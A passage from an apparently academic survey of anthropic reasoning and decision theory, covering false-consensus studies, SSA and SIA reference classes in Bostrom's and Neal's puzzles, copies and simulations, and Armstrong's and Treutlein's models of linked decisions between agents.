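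They were right about the example. If we count only the other two people, someone who said yes finds that a third of the others did too, on average, while someone who said no finds that two thirds of the others said yes. Your own answer is therefore evidence that the others answered differently, and assuming they are like you improves your estimate only because the group includes you. But Dawes was right about large populations. If the share saying yes is either 1/3 or 2/3 in a population of millions, the chance that a stranger said yes is also 5/9 if you said yes and 4/9 if you said no. A decision about cooperating depends on what the others do, so the large population is the relevant case.

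### How people weigh themselves

If students treated their own choice as one observation among many, its influence on their estimates should fade as they learned about other people. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested this with 222 students, who read about the Stanford experiment and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. The students then heard about one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty, and revised their estimates each time. They also reported whether they would have agreed themselves.

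Before hearing about anyone else's choice, students who would have worn the sign gave estimates 19.76 points higher than those who would not. After they heard about twenty people who had all agreed, the difference was still 14.89 points. Krueger and Clement calculated that it should have been 4.55 points, the effect of changing one observation in a sample of twenty. Counting the student's own choice as a twenty-first observation gives 1/23, or 4.3 points.

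The students gave too little weight to other people's choices, as well as seeming to give too much to their own. After twenty out of twenty people agree, a uniform prior puts the chance that the next person agrees at 95%, but the students' average estimates were 67% and 52%. Another 97 students did the same task with coloured chips, where their own preferences couldn't matter, and they too were slow to learn. Three quarters stayed at 50% after drawing a blue chip, and after twenty blue chips the average estimate was only 84%. In the sign study, the initial difference of about 20 points was smaller than the 33 points a uniform prior allows. It became excessive because it hardly shrank as the evidence came in.

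In another of their experiments, 97 students said whether criticism hurt them terribly and learned how one randomly chosen person had answered. Their own answer was associated with a difference of 21 points in their final estimates, and the other person's with less than 10. Neither warning people about the bias nor showing them the correct figure after each estimate removed it. Yet relying on their own answers helped them somewhat. The 122 students in the test of warnings and feedback were only slightly accurate about which of 40 statements were popular, and that accuracy almost vanished once Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers. But the students couldn't tell how typical they were. Those whose answers matched the majority's relied on themselves no more than those whose answers didn't.

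With the payoffs above, the error could change a decision. A 15-point gap is worth 1.5 in expected gifts, enough to justify paying 1, while the correct gap after twenty observations is worth only 0.43. But Krueger and Clement compared people who would wear the sign with people who wouldn't, and the difference between the two groups' estimates doesn't show how much any one person would revise an estimate after switching sides.

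### Voting as a sign of other votes

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. A student's vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but only one let students imagine that their voting could induce like-minded people to vote. Students given that theory were more likely to say they would vote. They seem to have treated their own turnout as a sign of other people's, as EDT would recommend if the correlation were real, although they reported only whether they intended to vote.

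Researchers have since used social projection, the tendency to expect others to act as you do, to explain why people cooperate in one-off games. *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that players who project their own attitudes onto others are more likely to cooperate. But people's beliefs about others could also influence their own choices. According to *Biased perceptions explain collective action deadlocks*, one of the best-replicated findings about public goods games is that people who expect cooperation cooperate more themselves. They may want to return a favour they expect to get. Krueger and Clement tested for this by varying whether students made their own choice before or after hearing about the others. Among those who heard first, 43% said they would wear the sign, compared with 31% of those who chose first, a difference that chance could explain.

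Berger (2018), in *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, directly tested a formal version of projection in a simple game with two options and found no evidence of it. One such game can't rule out projection in prisoner's dilemmas, but the result counts against projection as a general account of how people play. There is much stronger evidence that people's estimates of others' choices lean towards their own. A 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests, summarised in FORRT's *False Consensus Effect*, found a moderate effect.

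Even people who do project may be drawing the wrong conclusion. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* presents an argument that most people, by definition, choose as the majority does, so you should expect others to match you, and a self-interested player then has no reason not to cooperate. That last conclusion doesn't follow. If you know that 90% of people cooperate, you will match a random stranger 82% of the time, but the stranger is 90% likely to cooperate whichever option you pick. The argument works under EDT only if the stranger's chance of cooperating differs between your two options, and a high rate of matching doesn't guarantee that. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* objects more broadly that projection may explain a choice psychologically without making it rational.

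### What your reasons already tell you

The calculation treats your choice as if you were watching it from outside. But you know things about yourself before you choose, and some of them may screen off the choice, as the craving did for smokers in the tickle defence. Suppose everyone first feels inclined to cooperate or to decline, and nine people in ten follow their inclination. You don't know what proportion of people feel inclined to cooperate, so you use a uniform prior over it. Noticing that you feel inclined to cooperate raises your estimate that a stranger will cooperate from 50% to 63%. The estimate then stays at 63% whether you cooperate or decline, so under EDT you should decline.

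This assumes you know how often people follow their inclinations. Someone who has worked out the gap and is wondering whether to act on it may have no idea what other people do at that point. Her choice is then a sample of one from the people who have made the same calculation. If they make up one in twenty of the population, and the choices of people outside the group are independent of hers, the gap of 1/3 within her group becomes 1/60 for a random stranger. That is worth 0.17 to her, so she should decline, even though she has seen nobody else choose.

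The narrower group matters much less when the numbers are large. Suppose her group includes 50,000 of the million people still choosing and 50 of the thousand she has observed, and she can tell which 50. Her choice then shifts the expected number of cooperators by 50,000/53, or about 943, compared with 997 before the group was narrowed. Narrowing the group removes observed and unobserved people in the same proportion, so the shift falls sharply only when hardly any of the observed people remain.

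In Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, people ignored what they knew about their own reasons. The experiment had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some learned that people who tolerate the cold better after exercise tend to live longer, and others that such people tolerate it less well. In the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in whichever direction went with a long life. If you keep your arm in the water to get good news, how long you last is little evidence about your heart, because wanting good news doesn't cause good health. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggest that people can deceive themselves this way only when things are vague enough for them to see a deliberate act as something they merely observed. A voter's choice is better evidence about other voters, because they may be weighing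 the same reason for voting, and that reason can itself be a wish for good news.

### Whether you are a random draw

The formula also requires that you and the others be exchangeable, meaning that your probabilities would stay the same if any two people, including you, swapped places. Critics of Dawes objected that you are not a random draw from the population. He replied by asking why you should be any more or less informative about Stanford students than the previous student was. That is a good answer if you know nothing that sets you apart, but most people know much more about themselves than about a stranger.

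You can roughly allow for this by putting a probability w on your being a typical draw, and otherwise treating your choice as unrelated to anyone else's. If you have seen nobody else choose and would be equally likely to cooperate whether or not you are typical, the gap falls from 1/3 to w/3. Under EDT, you should then pay 1 for a possible gift of 10 only if w is above 30%. The gap can even be negative. Dawes describes a 1987 study by Hoch in which business students predicted how consumers would answer a survey, and the students' own answers were negatively related to the consumers'. People in that position would predict worse by treating themselves as typical than by ignoring their own answers.

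The other people you have observed may not be random draws either. In *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp propose that people judge a population by recalling members of their own social circles, who tend to resemble them. In one of their illustrations, 60% of the population votes red, but 72% of a red voter's circle does. If friendships are mutual and all circles are the same size, only 42% of a blue voter's circle is red. The two voters would then see a 30-point difference among their friends, so a survey could show false consensus even if nobody used their own choice as evidence. A voter who has counted her friends also can't treat them as a random sample of the electorate, or use their number as n in the formula.

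## Choosing the class of observers you count yourself among

A voter who treats her friends as a random sample of the electorate may misjudge an election by a few percentage points. The choice of reference class matters far more when you don't know how many observers the world contains. In some of Bostrom's examples, a person should regard an event as almost certain under one choice of class and as a one-in-ten-thousand chance under another.

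### Three formulas

Suppose you are unsure which of several possible worlds is real, and you give each a prior probability before considering your own place in it. Let D be the number of observers in a world who have exactly your evidence, and C the number who belong to your reference class. The probability of a world given your evidence is its prior multiplied by the factor below, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the worlds sum to one.

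| Rule | Factor |
|---|---|
| SIA | D |
| SSA with a wide class | D/C |
| SSA with the minimal class | 1 if D is at least 1, otherwise 0 |

The minimal class contains only observers with exactly your evidence, so their share of the class is 1 in any world that contains at least one of them. If you can't tell whether a world contains such an observer, you use the chance that it does in place of the share.

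SIA treats you as drawn from all possible observers, which multiplies a world's prior by C, the number of observers in your class in that world. If D of them have your evidence, the probability of that evidence is D/C, so C cancels and leaves a factor of D. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that SIA therefore gives the same answer for any class wide enough to include everyone who could have seen what you see, whereas the answer from SSA alone can depend on the class.

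Two examples from *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, show how the three rules differ. In Incubator, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates a black-bearded observer and a white-bearded one, in separate rooms. On tails it creates only the black-bearded one. Observers spend an hour in the dark before the lights come on and they see their beards in a mirror. In the other example, three observers sit in three rooms, and each knows the colour of his own beard. On one theory two of the beards are black, and on another, equally plausible theory only one is.

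| | SIA | SSA, all observers | SSA, minimal class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator in the dark: probability of heads | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Incubator, after you see a black beard: probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Three rooms, and your beard is black: probability that two are black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the three-rooms example, someone who uses the minimal class learns nothing from his black beard, although one theory predicts twice as many black beards as the other. Bostrom rejects the minimal class because it would cause the same problem in cosmology. In a big enough universe, bad luck and faulty instruments will lead somebody to make almost any observation, so every theory predicts that someone sees what we see. With the minimal class, no measurement could then favour one theory over another.

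### Moments instead of people

Bostrom first stated SSA for whole observers. *Observation Selection Theory* applies it instead to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life. In one example, the only observer who ever exists is a man with severe amnesia. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. Posters in both rooms explain the set-up. He knows which observer he is, so a rule about whole observers doesn't help him work out which room he is in. If he treats the present moment as a random draw from all his moments, he should be two-thirds confident of being in Room 1. The length of a moment doesn't matter, provided all moments are equally long.

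Sleeping Beauty has other observer-moments besides her wakings. *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the book's last chapter, considers a version where Beauty exists only for the experiment and learns on Monday afternoon what day it is. She has three moments if the coin lands heads (Sunday, Monday morning and Monday afternoon) and a fourth, on Tuesday, if it lands tails. She has just woken without knowing the day in one of the three moments if the coin lands heads, and in two of the four if it lands tails. If her class includes all her moments, her probability of heads is (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/4), or 2/5. If it also includes n moments from other people's lives, the fractions 1/3 and 2/4 become 1/(n + 3) and 2/(n + 4), and her probability approaches 1/3 as n grows. SSA can therefore make Beauty a halfer or very nearly a thirder, depending on which observer-moments she includes in her class.

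### The wounded deer

In Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Adam and Eve are the first two people. They know that if they have a child, their line will eventually number N people, including them, and that otherwise there will only ever be two people. Ordinary evidence makes the two outcomes equally likely. A serpent tells them not to worry about having a child.

Two people have evidence that they are the first pair in either case, so D is 2. If the class includes all observers, C is N for the large line and 2 for the small one. The factors are 2/N and 1, so the large line has a probability of (2/N) / (2/N + 1), or 2/(N + 2). If N is two billion, that is about one in a billion. Statistics on how often couples conceive can't change Eve's conclusion, because they only supply the prior of one half.

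Under SIA the probability stays at 1/2 because the factor is D, which is 2 either way. It also stays at 1/2 if the class contains only the first pair, because C is then 2 either way.

In the next case, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The prior chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand. Their line will stop at two people if the deer comes and grow to two billion if it doesn't. Using SSA with all observers in the class, Adam multiplies the prior for no deer by one billionth and gets odds of about 100,000 to 1 that a deer will come, so he concludes that he doesn't need to hunt. Without the plan, the size of his line wouldn't depend on the deer, and the chance would still be one in ten thousand.

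Adam can repeat this every morning if he intends to have enough descendants. The prior chance of getting a deer ten mornings in a row is one in 10⁴⁰, so he would need to intend to have more than 10⁴⁰ descendants. In another version, the couple make the same kind of plan about the top card of a pack that Adam has shuffled, and they seem to choose the card after the shuffle.

### Gamma rays and a quantum device

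Bostrom had already discussed such cases in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001). UN++ is a stable, all-powerful world government in the year 2100. Astronomers warn it of a series of gamma ray bursts that would damage human settlements, each with a 90% chance of happening. UN++ resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who ever live by m. If m is 1,000 and the reference class includes all humans, the odds of each burst fall from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of about 0.9%. With ten bursts, UN++ can be 91% confident that none will happen.

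Quantum Joe is alone in the universe. He builds a device that outputs a random digit and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. The physical chance of a zero is 10%. Under SSA, if Joe includes the clones in his reference class, he divides the weight of the other digits by 10,001 and becomes 99.9% confident of a zero.

Joe seems to violate the Principal Principle, under which our confidence in an event should roughly match its objective chance when we know that chance. The principle doesn't apply to people with special information about the outcome, such as a reliable prophecy. Bostrom argues that Joe's knowledge of his own early position counts as special information, because objective chances don't reflect who anyone is. This makes Joe's belief consistent with the principle, but anyone who finds it absurd for Joe to overrule known physics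 will hardly find it less absurd as a result.

### What power Adam has

Bostrom holds that SSA gives Adam a false belief about deer but no power over them. An onlooker outside the reference class who knew everything Adam knows, except for facts like "I am one of the first two people", would still put the chance of a deer appearing at one in ten thousand after hearing of the plan. For Adam, the plan is evidence that a deer will appear but doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. If Adam had made the plan, almost certainly no deer would have come, because the nearest possible world in which he makes it has the same laws of nature as ours and the same deer in the same places.

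Adam can follow this reasoning, but he can't use it, because it relies on our knowledge that billions of people came after him. If he knew that, he could deduce that the plan would fail, because once he has made it, he will have descendants only if no deer comes. Bostrom compares him to the ten prisoners in red cells who bet on blue and were rational but unlucky. The comparison is imperfect, as Bostrom partly concedes, because Adam knows that he is one of the first two people, while the prisoners can't tell that they are the exceptions.

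UN++ makes the worry more pressing because we might be able to build such a government. If we can adopt the plan, and adopting it would give us good reason to expect no bursts, it may seem that we already have power over distant stars. Bostrom replies that the probability of no bursts given the plan can be high even though adopting the plan would not prevent them. SSA also makes it very unlikely that anyone will carry out the plan. For a single burst and an m of 1,000, the weight of the worlds where UN++ adopts it is multiplied by 0.1 + 0.9/1,000, or about a tenth. For ten bursts, it falls to about one ten-billionth of what it was.

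If a burst would be bad enough, a UN++ that follows EDT adopts the plan, because adopting it is evidence that there will be fewer bursts. The plan is like John's dollar for red lights. Seen from outside, worlds with the plan suffer as many bursts as worlds without it. The plan only adds later people to the worlds that suffer bursts, so by SSA an early person is less likely to be living in one of them. A UN++ that follows CDT rejects the plan on any ordinary view of causation. Bostrom notes that its position is stranger if a long run of such coincidences would itself count as causation. UN++'s choice would then be evidence about whether it has the power to prevent bursts, and it should choose whatever it expects to choose.

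### A class that changes with what you know

Bostrom calls the advice to Eve, Adam and Joe "deeply counterintuitive", and his remedy is to let the reference class vary from one observer-moment to another. In Incubator, the moments in the dark form one class, the moments when you know your beard is black form another, and the moments when you know it is white form a third. The probability of heads is then 1/2 in the dark and still 1/2 after you see a black beard.

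This seems to break the usual rules for learning. In the dark, you can already work out that heads has a probability of 1/3 if your beard is black, so when the lights come on and you see that it is black, ordinary updating takes you to 1/3. Bostrom replies that you have also lost information, because a moment ago you could truly think "this moment is a dark one", and now you can't. He claims that this loss permits you to change classes, but not that it forces you to.

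Adam can use the same permission. People born later know how his plan turned out, so their moments differ from his when he wonders about the deer. If he leaves them out of his reference class, the probability that a deer appears stays at one in ten thousand.

Bostrom sets limits on the class but gives no exact rule. It must be wider than the minimal class, or we could not test cosmological theories by observation, and narrower than the class of all observer-moments if you want to avoid Adam's conclusion. He suspects that these limits leave some room for personal judgement, as there is in choosing prior probabilities. *Observation Selection Theory Applied* counts an argument as scientifically sound if it works for any class that a reasonable person could choose. Trusting measurements of the cosmic background radiation passes this test because it requires a class only slightly wider than the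 minimal one. The deer argument fails because it needs a class that also includes billions of people in very different situations from Adam's.

Critics of SSA complain that such classes are made up. Nobody has identified a fact about the world that makes one class correct, and Bostrom adjusts his classes to get the answers he wants. A class containing only people who know that their beards are black gives the wrong answer of 1/2 in the three rooms, but adding people who know that theirs are white gives the unwanted 1/3 in Incubator. Bostrom could reply that the class should contain only people who still have the question to answer. This would exclude a white-bearded observer in Incubator, who knows that the coin landed heads, but include everyone in the three rooms, since they are all still unsure which theory is true.

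But that rule fails in another case. Suppose a coin toss produces a hundred black-bearded observers on heads, and one black-bearded and 99 white-bearded observers on tails. The white-bearded observers know that the coin landed tails, so the rule excludes them, and a black-bearded observer's credence in heads stays at 1/2. Both SIA and SSA with all observers give 100/101, as does the reasoning that lets cosmologists learn from observations in a big universe. Bostrom therefore still lacks a principle for limiting the reference class that yields all the answers he wants.

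Neal also rejects the comparison with prior probabilities. A prior expresses beliefs about the world, while choosing whether to count apes or computer-enhanced descendants is at most an ethical judgement, which shouldn't affect beliefs about facts. His main example is the Doomsday Argument, which puts us in Adam's place. Suppose you are roughly the 60 billionth human, and the total will be either 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴, with even odds. If your class is all humans, SSA cuts the odds on the larger total to 1 in 1,000. Then archaeologists discover that a further 100 billion people lived in ancient China, raising the smaller total to 2 × 10¹¹. Your odds on the larger total double to 1 in 500. Neal finds it absurd that news about ancient China should make us more hopeful about colonising the galaxy.

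### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA blocks the Doomsday Argument, as Ken Olum argued in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. On his account, you are more likely to exist if humanity lasts a long time, and this exactly offsets the argument's shift in probability towards early extinction.

One objection to the self-indication assumption (SIA) is that it favours crowded universes. Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher considers two cosmological theories that the ordinary evidence supports equally. In Neal's version, one predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. Physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between them, but the philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the crowded theory a trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment favoured the other theory by a million to one, she would still consider the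 crowded theory a million times more likely. SIA would also favour an infinite universe over any finite one by an infinite margin. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković reject Olum's defence of SIA and argue that we can escape the Doomsday Argument without it.

A forum essay, *the unpresumptuous philosopher*, replies that SSA is just as presumptuous as SIA. If the extra species all live in places that are plainly not Earth, D is the same under both theories, and SIA doesn't change the physicists' odds. But a follower of SSA whose class includes every species gives odds of a trillion to one against the crowded theory. Extreme confidence is therefore no reason to prefer SSA with a wide class to SIA, though it may be a reason to distrust both.

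Neal goes further and defends SIA's verdict in some cases. Suppose one theory allows planets like Earth around any star, and another allows them only in a region containing a tenth of the stars. Nobody knows whether the Sun is in that region. SIA favours the first theory by ten to one. Imagine that a few beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. Those in the Sun discover that it has an inhabited planet. This was ten times as likely under the first theory, so they favour that theory by ten to one, without using any special rule about observers. Once we have talked to them, they know everything we know, so it would be odd for us to disagree with them.

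The argument doesn't quite refute SSA. If humans and star-beings belong to one class, they also agree under SSA, but the figure they agree on depends on how many star-beings there are, which seems irrelevant. Neal also limits his defence to theories that disagree about how densely observers fill the universe. When theories disagree about the size of the universe, he thinks the philosopher's case supports no clear conclusion.

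### Doing without a class

Neal's own method, full non-indexical conditioning, uses no reference class. You condition on the fact that someone has all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but not on the fact that this person is you. If each of n observers has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. While this chance is small, it is close to nε, so a world with twice as many such observers gets about twice the weight, as it does under SIA. Beauty's wakings would differ in small ways. For example, a fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Two wakings therefore give two chances for the exact experience she is having, so her answer is 1/3.

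This is the minimal-class calculation with realistic detail added. In the three rooms, two black-bearded strangers are twice as likely as one to include somebody with your exact memories, so even with the minimal class you should favour the first theory by two to one. The minimal class then fails only if the universe is so large that somebody is bound to have your memories. Neal estimates that the observable universe contains at most about 10⁴² observers, while the number of possible sets of human memories has about 30 billion digits.

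He sets larger universes aside for most of his argument because he thinks fantastic assumptions lead to bad reasoning. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik agrees that the method works well for small finite cases but finds that it has problems in a large enough multiverse.

The forum post *Anthropics* raises another objection, which applies even in a small universe. Suppose it is equally likely that there is one of you or 99 identical copies. As long as the copies remember the same things, somebody has your memories either way, and the odds stay even. Each copy then tosses a coin 20 times in private. Any given sequence is about 99 times as likely to occur somewhere among 99 copies as with just one, so whatever you see, you become 99% confident that there are 99 of you. You could have predicted this before the first toss. If you then forget all but the last toss, your confidence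 drops to about two thirds. Beauty's confidence also shifts predictably between Sunday and Monday, but only after a waking that might be one of two, whereas here the tosses alone cause the shift. Under SIA, you would have been 99% confident from the start.

### Tapes, copies and numbers

All of these rules depend on who has your evidence, and that question may have no clear answer. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, begin with a computer that simulates your brain, and they assume the simulation would be conscious. It couldn't tell that it was a simulation, so it would have your evidence. If you know that someone will copy your brain into 100 simulations tonight, then when you wake up tomorrow you should give odds of 100 to 1 that you are one of them.

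Schneider and Olum next add a second computer that copies each state of the first without calculating anything. We might exclude it because its states don't cause one another. But suppose it copies each state and then also calculates it, overwriting the data with identical data. It is hard to believe that this redundant calculation creates an observer. If the copying computer counts, a magnetic tape that stores the same states may count too, and so may a compressed version of the tape. The states are also just long numbers, and a mathematical function generates the sequence whether or not any machine runs it. Schneider and Olum find no clear point at which to stop counting these cases as observers.

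They also find no good way to count duplicates. Suppose ten groups of 100 identical simulations bet on a race with ten horses, each group on a different horse. If identical simulations count as one observer, each has a 1/10 chance of winning. After the race, a programmer makes an unnoticeable change to each winner, so that no two are identical. The winners now count as 100 observers and the losers as 9, so the chance of having won rises to 100/109. Counting every duplicate separately avoids this change, but then a computer that runs one simulation and performs each calculation twice for reliability seems to contain two observers.

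If so, followers of SIA, or of SSA with a wide class, would have to change their probabilities when an engineer adds backup hardware. Duplicates make no difference with the minimal class, because one observer is enough. But if mathematical functions count as observers, every world contains someone with your evidence, so evidence cannot rule out any world. Schneider and Olum are still reluctant to give up this kind of reasoning, because they know of no other way to make sense of probability in a universe full of copies.

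### From the deer to the decision

Adam can use a rule and a way of counting to work out how likely a deer is, but he still has to decide whether to make the plan. Suppose a deer has a utility of 100 for him and making the plan has a utility of −1, ignoring the value of having descendants.

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, all observers | Make the plan (about 99, against 0.01 without it) | Don't make it |
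| SIA, or SSA with only the first pair | Don't make it (−0.99, against 0.01 without it) | Don't make it |

Under CDT, Adam uses the same probability of a deer for both options, so making the plan lowers his expected utility by 1. He makes the plan only if he combines EDT with a class that includes his descendants. Since giving up either EDT or that class would avoid the plan, someone who finds it absurd can't tell from this case alone which is wrong.

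The reference class also doesn't determine whose welfare Adam should count, although Armstrong sees a parallel between the two questions. It doesn't determine whose decisions are linked to Adam's either. The billions of descendants who make the deer look certain have no part in the plan. They will exist only if it fails, and Adam has no reason to think that any of their choices are linked to his. But the choices of the twins behind doors A and B are linked, although neither twin belongs to the other's minimal class.

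## Which agents can be modelled as one decision-maker

Each of the twins behind doors A and B can infer "if I cooperate, she will too" only if she has a reason to think that their choices must match. Perfect copies have a very good reason, much stronger than that of agents who merely resemble each other. Agents who differ in what they know, like or want fall between these cases, and each kind of difference can make the inference fail in a different way.

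### The same reasoning on the same facts

The forum essay *Can you control the past* describes close to the strongest possible case for modelling two agents as one decision-maker. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move the two of you far apart and have you play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so you and your copy must make the same choice as long as you face the same situation.

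In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter proposed that people who are not copies can use similar reasoning, which he called superrationality. Gloor (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell* that agents who reason alike about similar problems will probably reach the same conclusion, so the outcome will be symmetric. The symmetric outcomes in the twins' game are 9 each and 0 each, so a superrational player cooperates. Causal theorists deny that either player can choose which symmetric outcome occurs.

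Even perfect copies can act differently if they randomise. Suppose two copies each have a button, and each gets 10 if exactly one of them presses. If they don't randomise, either both press or neither does, and they get nothing. If each independently presses with probability p, the chance that exactly one does is 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1/2, which gives each an expected payoff of 5. As Armstrong points out, copies who randomise would both choose the same probability.

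Agents with the same evidence can also choose differently. An appendix to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that even agents who know they all go through the same deliberation could do so, because of unconscious factors. If these factors affect only whether each twin acts on her conclusion, and she does the opposite one time in ten, concluding that she should cooperate is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.9 = 8.1. Concluding that she should decline is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.9, so cooperating is still much better. But if unconscious factors affect the deliberation itself, the twins may reach different conclusions, and each has to estimate how often that happens, as she would with a stranger.

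### When the facts differ but the problem does not

Copies' choices can also stay linked when their information differs. One forum post imagines "semi-clones" who grew up in different countries and have different personalities and favourite ice creams, but solve a narrow range of decision problems in exactly the same way. They will choose alike on those problems as long as none of their differences affects the answer. Conitzer's two-room case, discussed later, relies on two situations that differ only in such irrelevant ways.

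Different information can even help copies that follow the same rule, by letting them act differently. In the button game, suppose one copy's door is marked A and the other's B. If both follow the rule "press if your letter is A", exactly one presses and each gets 10, twice what they can expect from randomising. Both have to choose this rule over "press if your letter is B", but they might do so because A comes first in the alphabet.

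To use this kind of link, you need to know which facts in your situation correspond to which facts in hers, and which of her acts corresponds to yours. Drescher, who commented on early versions of decision theories built on shared computations, points out that two systems with different hardware and algorithms can count as running the same computation if their answers match under some mapping of inputs and outputs. This leaves a lot of room for choice about what counts as the same computation. Drescher also worries that a theory that treats two systems as changing together has assumed the link it was supposed to justify. He thinks this objection matters more when the systems are only approximately similar than when they run identical code.

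### Linkings that come true when believed

For agents who are not identical, Armstrong looks for self-confirming linkings. A linking is a restriction on the agents' joint decisions, and it is self-confirming if the agents make it true whenever they both believe it. Suppose both twins believe that they will choose alike. Each then compares 9 for cooperating with 0 for declining and cooperates, so the belief is true. If both instead believe that they will choose oppositely, each compares −1 for cooperating with 10 for declining. Both decline, so they choose alike and the belief is false.

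Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking. On Armstrong's account, they believe something like "the other agent will act as if our decisions were independent". If both twins believe this, both decline, and neither sees anything to contradict it. The twins therefore can't use self-confirmation to choose between the two beliefs. Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT), an agent implements a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking. Armstrong defends ADT by the gains it makes possible and does not claim that it is the ideal decision theory. Those gains require both agents to take part. If you accept the linking and the other player follows CDT, you pay 1 and get nothing.

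Armstrong's example with non-identical agents uses a version of Sleeping Beauty. A fair coin is tossed, and one agent is offered a coupon if it lands heads, while two agents are each offered one if it lands tails. Each coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The agents care only about raising money for a shared cause. If they all buy at a price of £x, the cause's expected gain in pounds is 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x, so they should buy at any price below £2/3.

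Now give each agent an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5 pence above its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. Suppose this makes every coupon bought worth 5 pence more to her, whoever buys it and however the coin landed. If she assumes that all the agents choose alike, buying means 1.5 coupons on average, which adds 7.5 pence. Her break-even price therefore rises by 5 pence, to about 71.7 pence. At three different prices, agents who assume that they choose alike would calculate as follows:

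| Price | Value of buying if she is indifferent to the colour | Value of buying if she likes it | Do two agents choose alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60p | +10p | +17.5p | Yes, both buy |
| 70p | −5p | +2.5p | Only if their tastes match |
| 75p | −12.5p | −5p | Yes, both decline |

Agents who assume they will all make the same choice do so at any price below £2/3 or above £2/3 plus 5 pence. In between, the assumption is false whenever one agent likes the colour and the other doesn't, which happens half the time when there are two of them. Armstrong concludes that neither agent will buy in this range. An agent who likes the colour but treats her purchase as hers alone, and gives tails a probability of 1/2, values a coupon at 55 pence, so she declines to pay 70 pence. An agent who is indifferent to the colour declines too, so they make the same choice, but only because they didn't assume that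 they would.

So a difference between two agents breaks the link between them only for decisions that the difference could change. Armstrong doesn't consider links that are merely likely to hold, which are the kind most people would have with each other.

### From a decision to a negotiation

The coupon agents want money for the same cause. Armstrong notes that agents who want different things can disagree about who should get most of the gains from cooperating, which turns a simple decision into a negotiation. Identical agents avoid this problem because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense if they both use the same strategy.

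*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice gets one unit of utility for each unit either of them spends on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so a person who spends s units on them produces √(2s) units of utility for him. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Both could do better if Bob spent some of his units on Alice's goals and she spent some of hers on his.

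To infer that Bob will do the same as she does, Alice first has to know what would count as the same. Suppose each spends half their resources on the other's goals. Bob gets 5.4, but Alice gets only 7.5, less than she had without cooperating. Or suppose each spends the same amount on Bob's goals. Any amount from 1.25 to 2.5 leaves neither worse off than before. Alice prefers 1.25, which gives her 12.5 and Bob 3.16, but Bob prefers 2.5, which gives him 4.47 and Alice 10.

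Treutlein therefore models such cases as bargaining problems, although the agents never bargain. One well-known answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains. Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 on Bob's goals, giving her 11.3 and him 3.8. Treutlein suggests that similar agents might each settle on this solution because it follows from plausible principles that they could all accept. But Treutlein shows that the solution can be unstable in larger groups, because some members may do better by leaving and compromising only with each other, which can't happen with a single decision-maker.

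Sometimes who belongs to the group depends on what its members decide. The forum post about semi-clones discusses a version of Parfit's Hitchhiker, a puzzle about a driver who rescues people from the desert only if they will pay him once they reach town. Suppose there are a hundred hitchhikers who all decide alike. The driver can tell whether they would pay, but he rescues one of them either way, and nobody who reaches town knows whether she is that one. Let rescue be worth 1,000 and the payment 100. If they would pay, all hundred reach town and get 900 each. If they would refuse, one reaches town and gets 1,000, and the other 99 get nothing. Refusing is therefore better on average for the people who reach town (1,000 against 900), but paying is better on average for all hundred (900 against 10).

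The post also considers a reference class of everyone who could be in the agent's position under at least one of the options. With this class, adding an option that nobody would take can change which of the other options is better. In the post's example, option A gives two people an average of 3 and option B gives them an average of 4, so B is better. Adding a third option, a button that causes a catastrophe and that nobody would press, brings a third person into the class, because she would be in the same position if someone pressed it. The averages become 2 for A and −333 for B, so A is now better.

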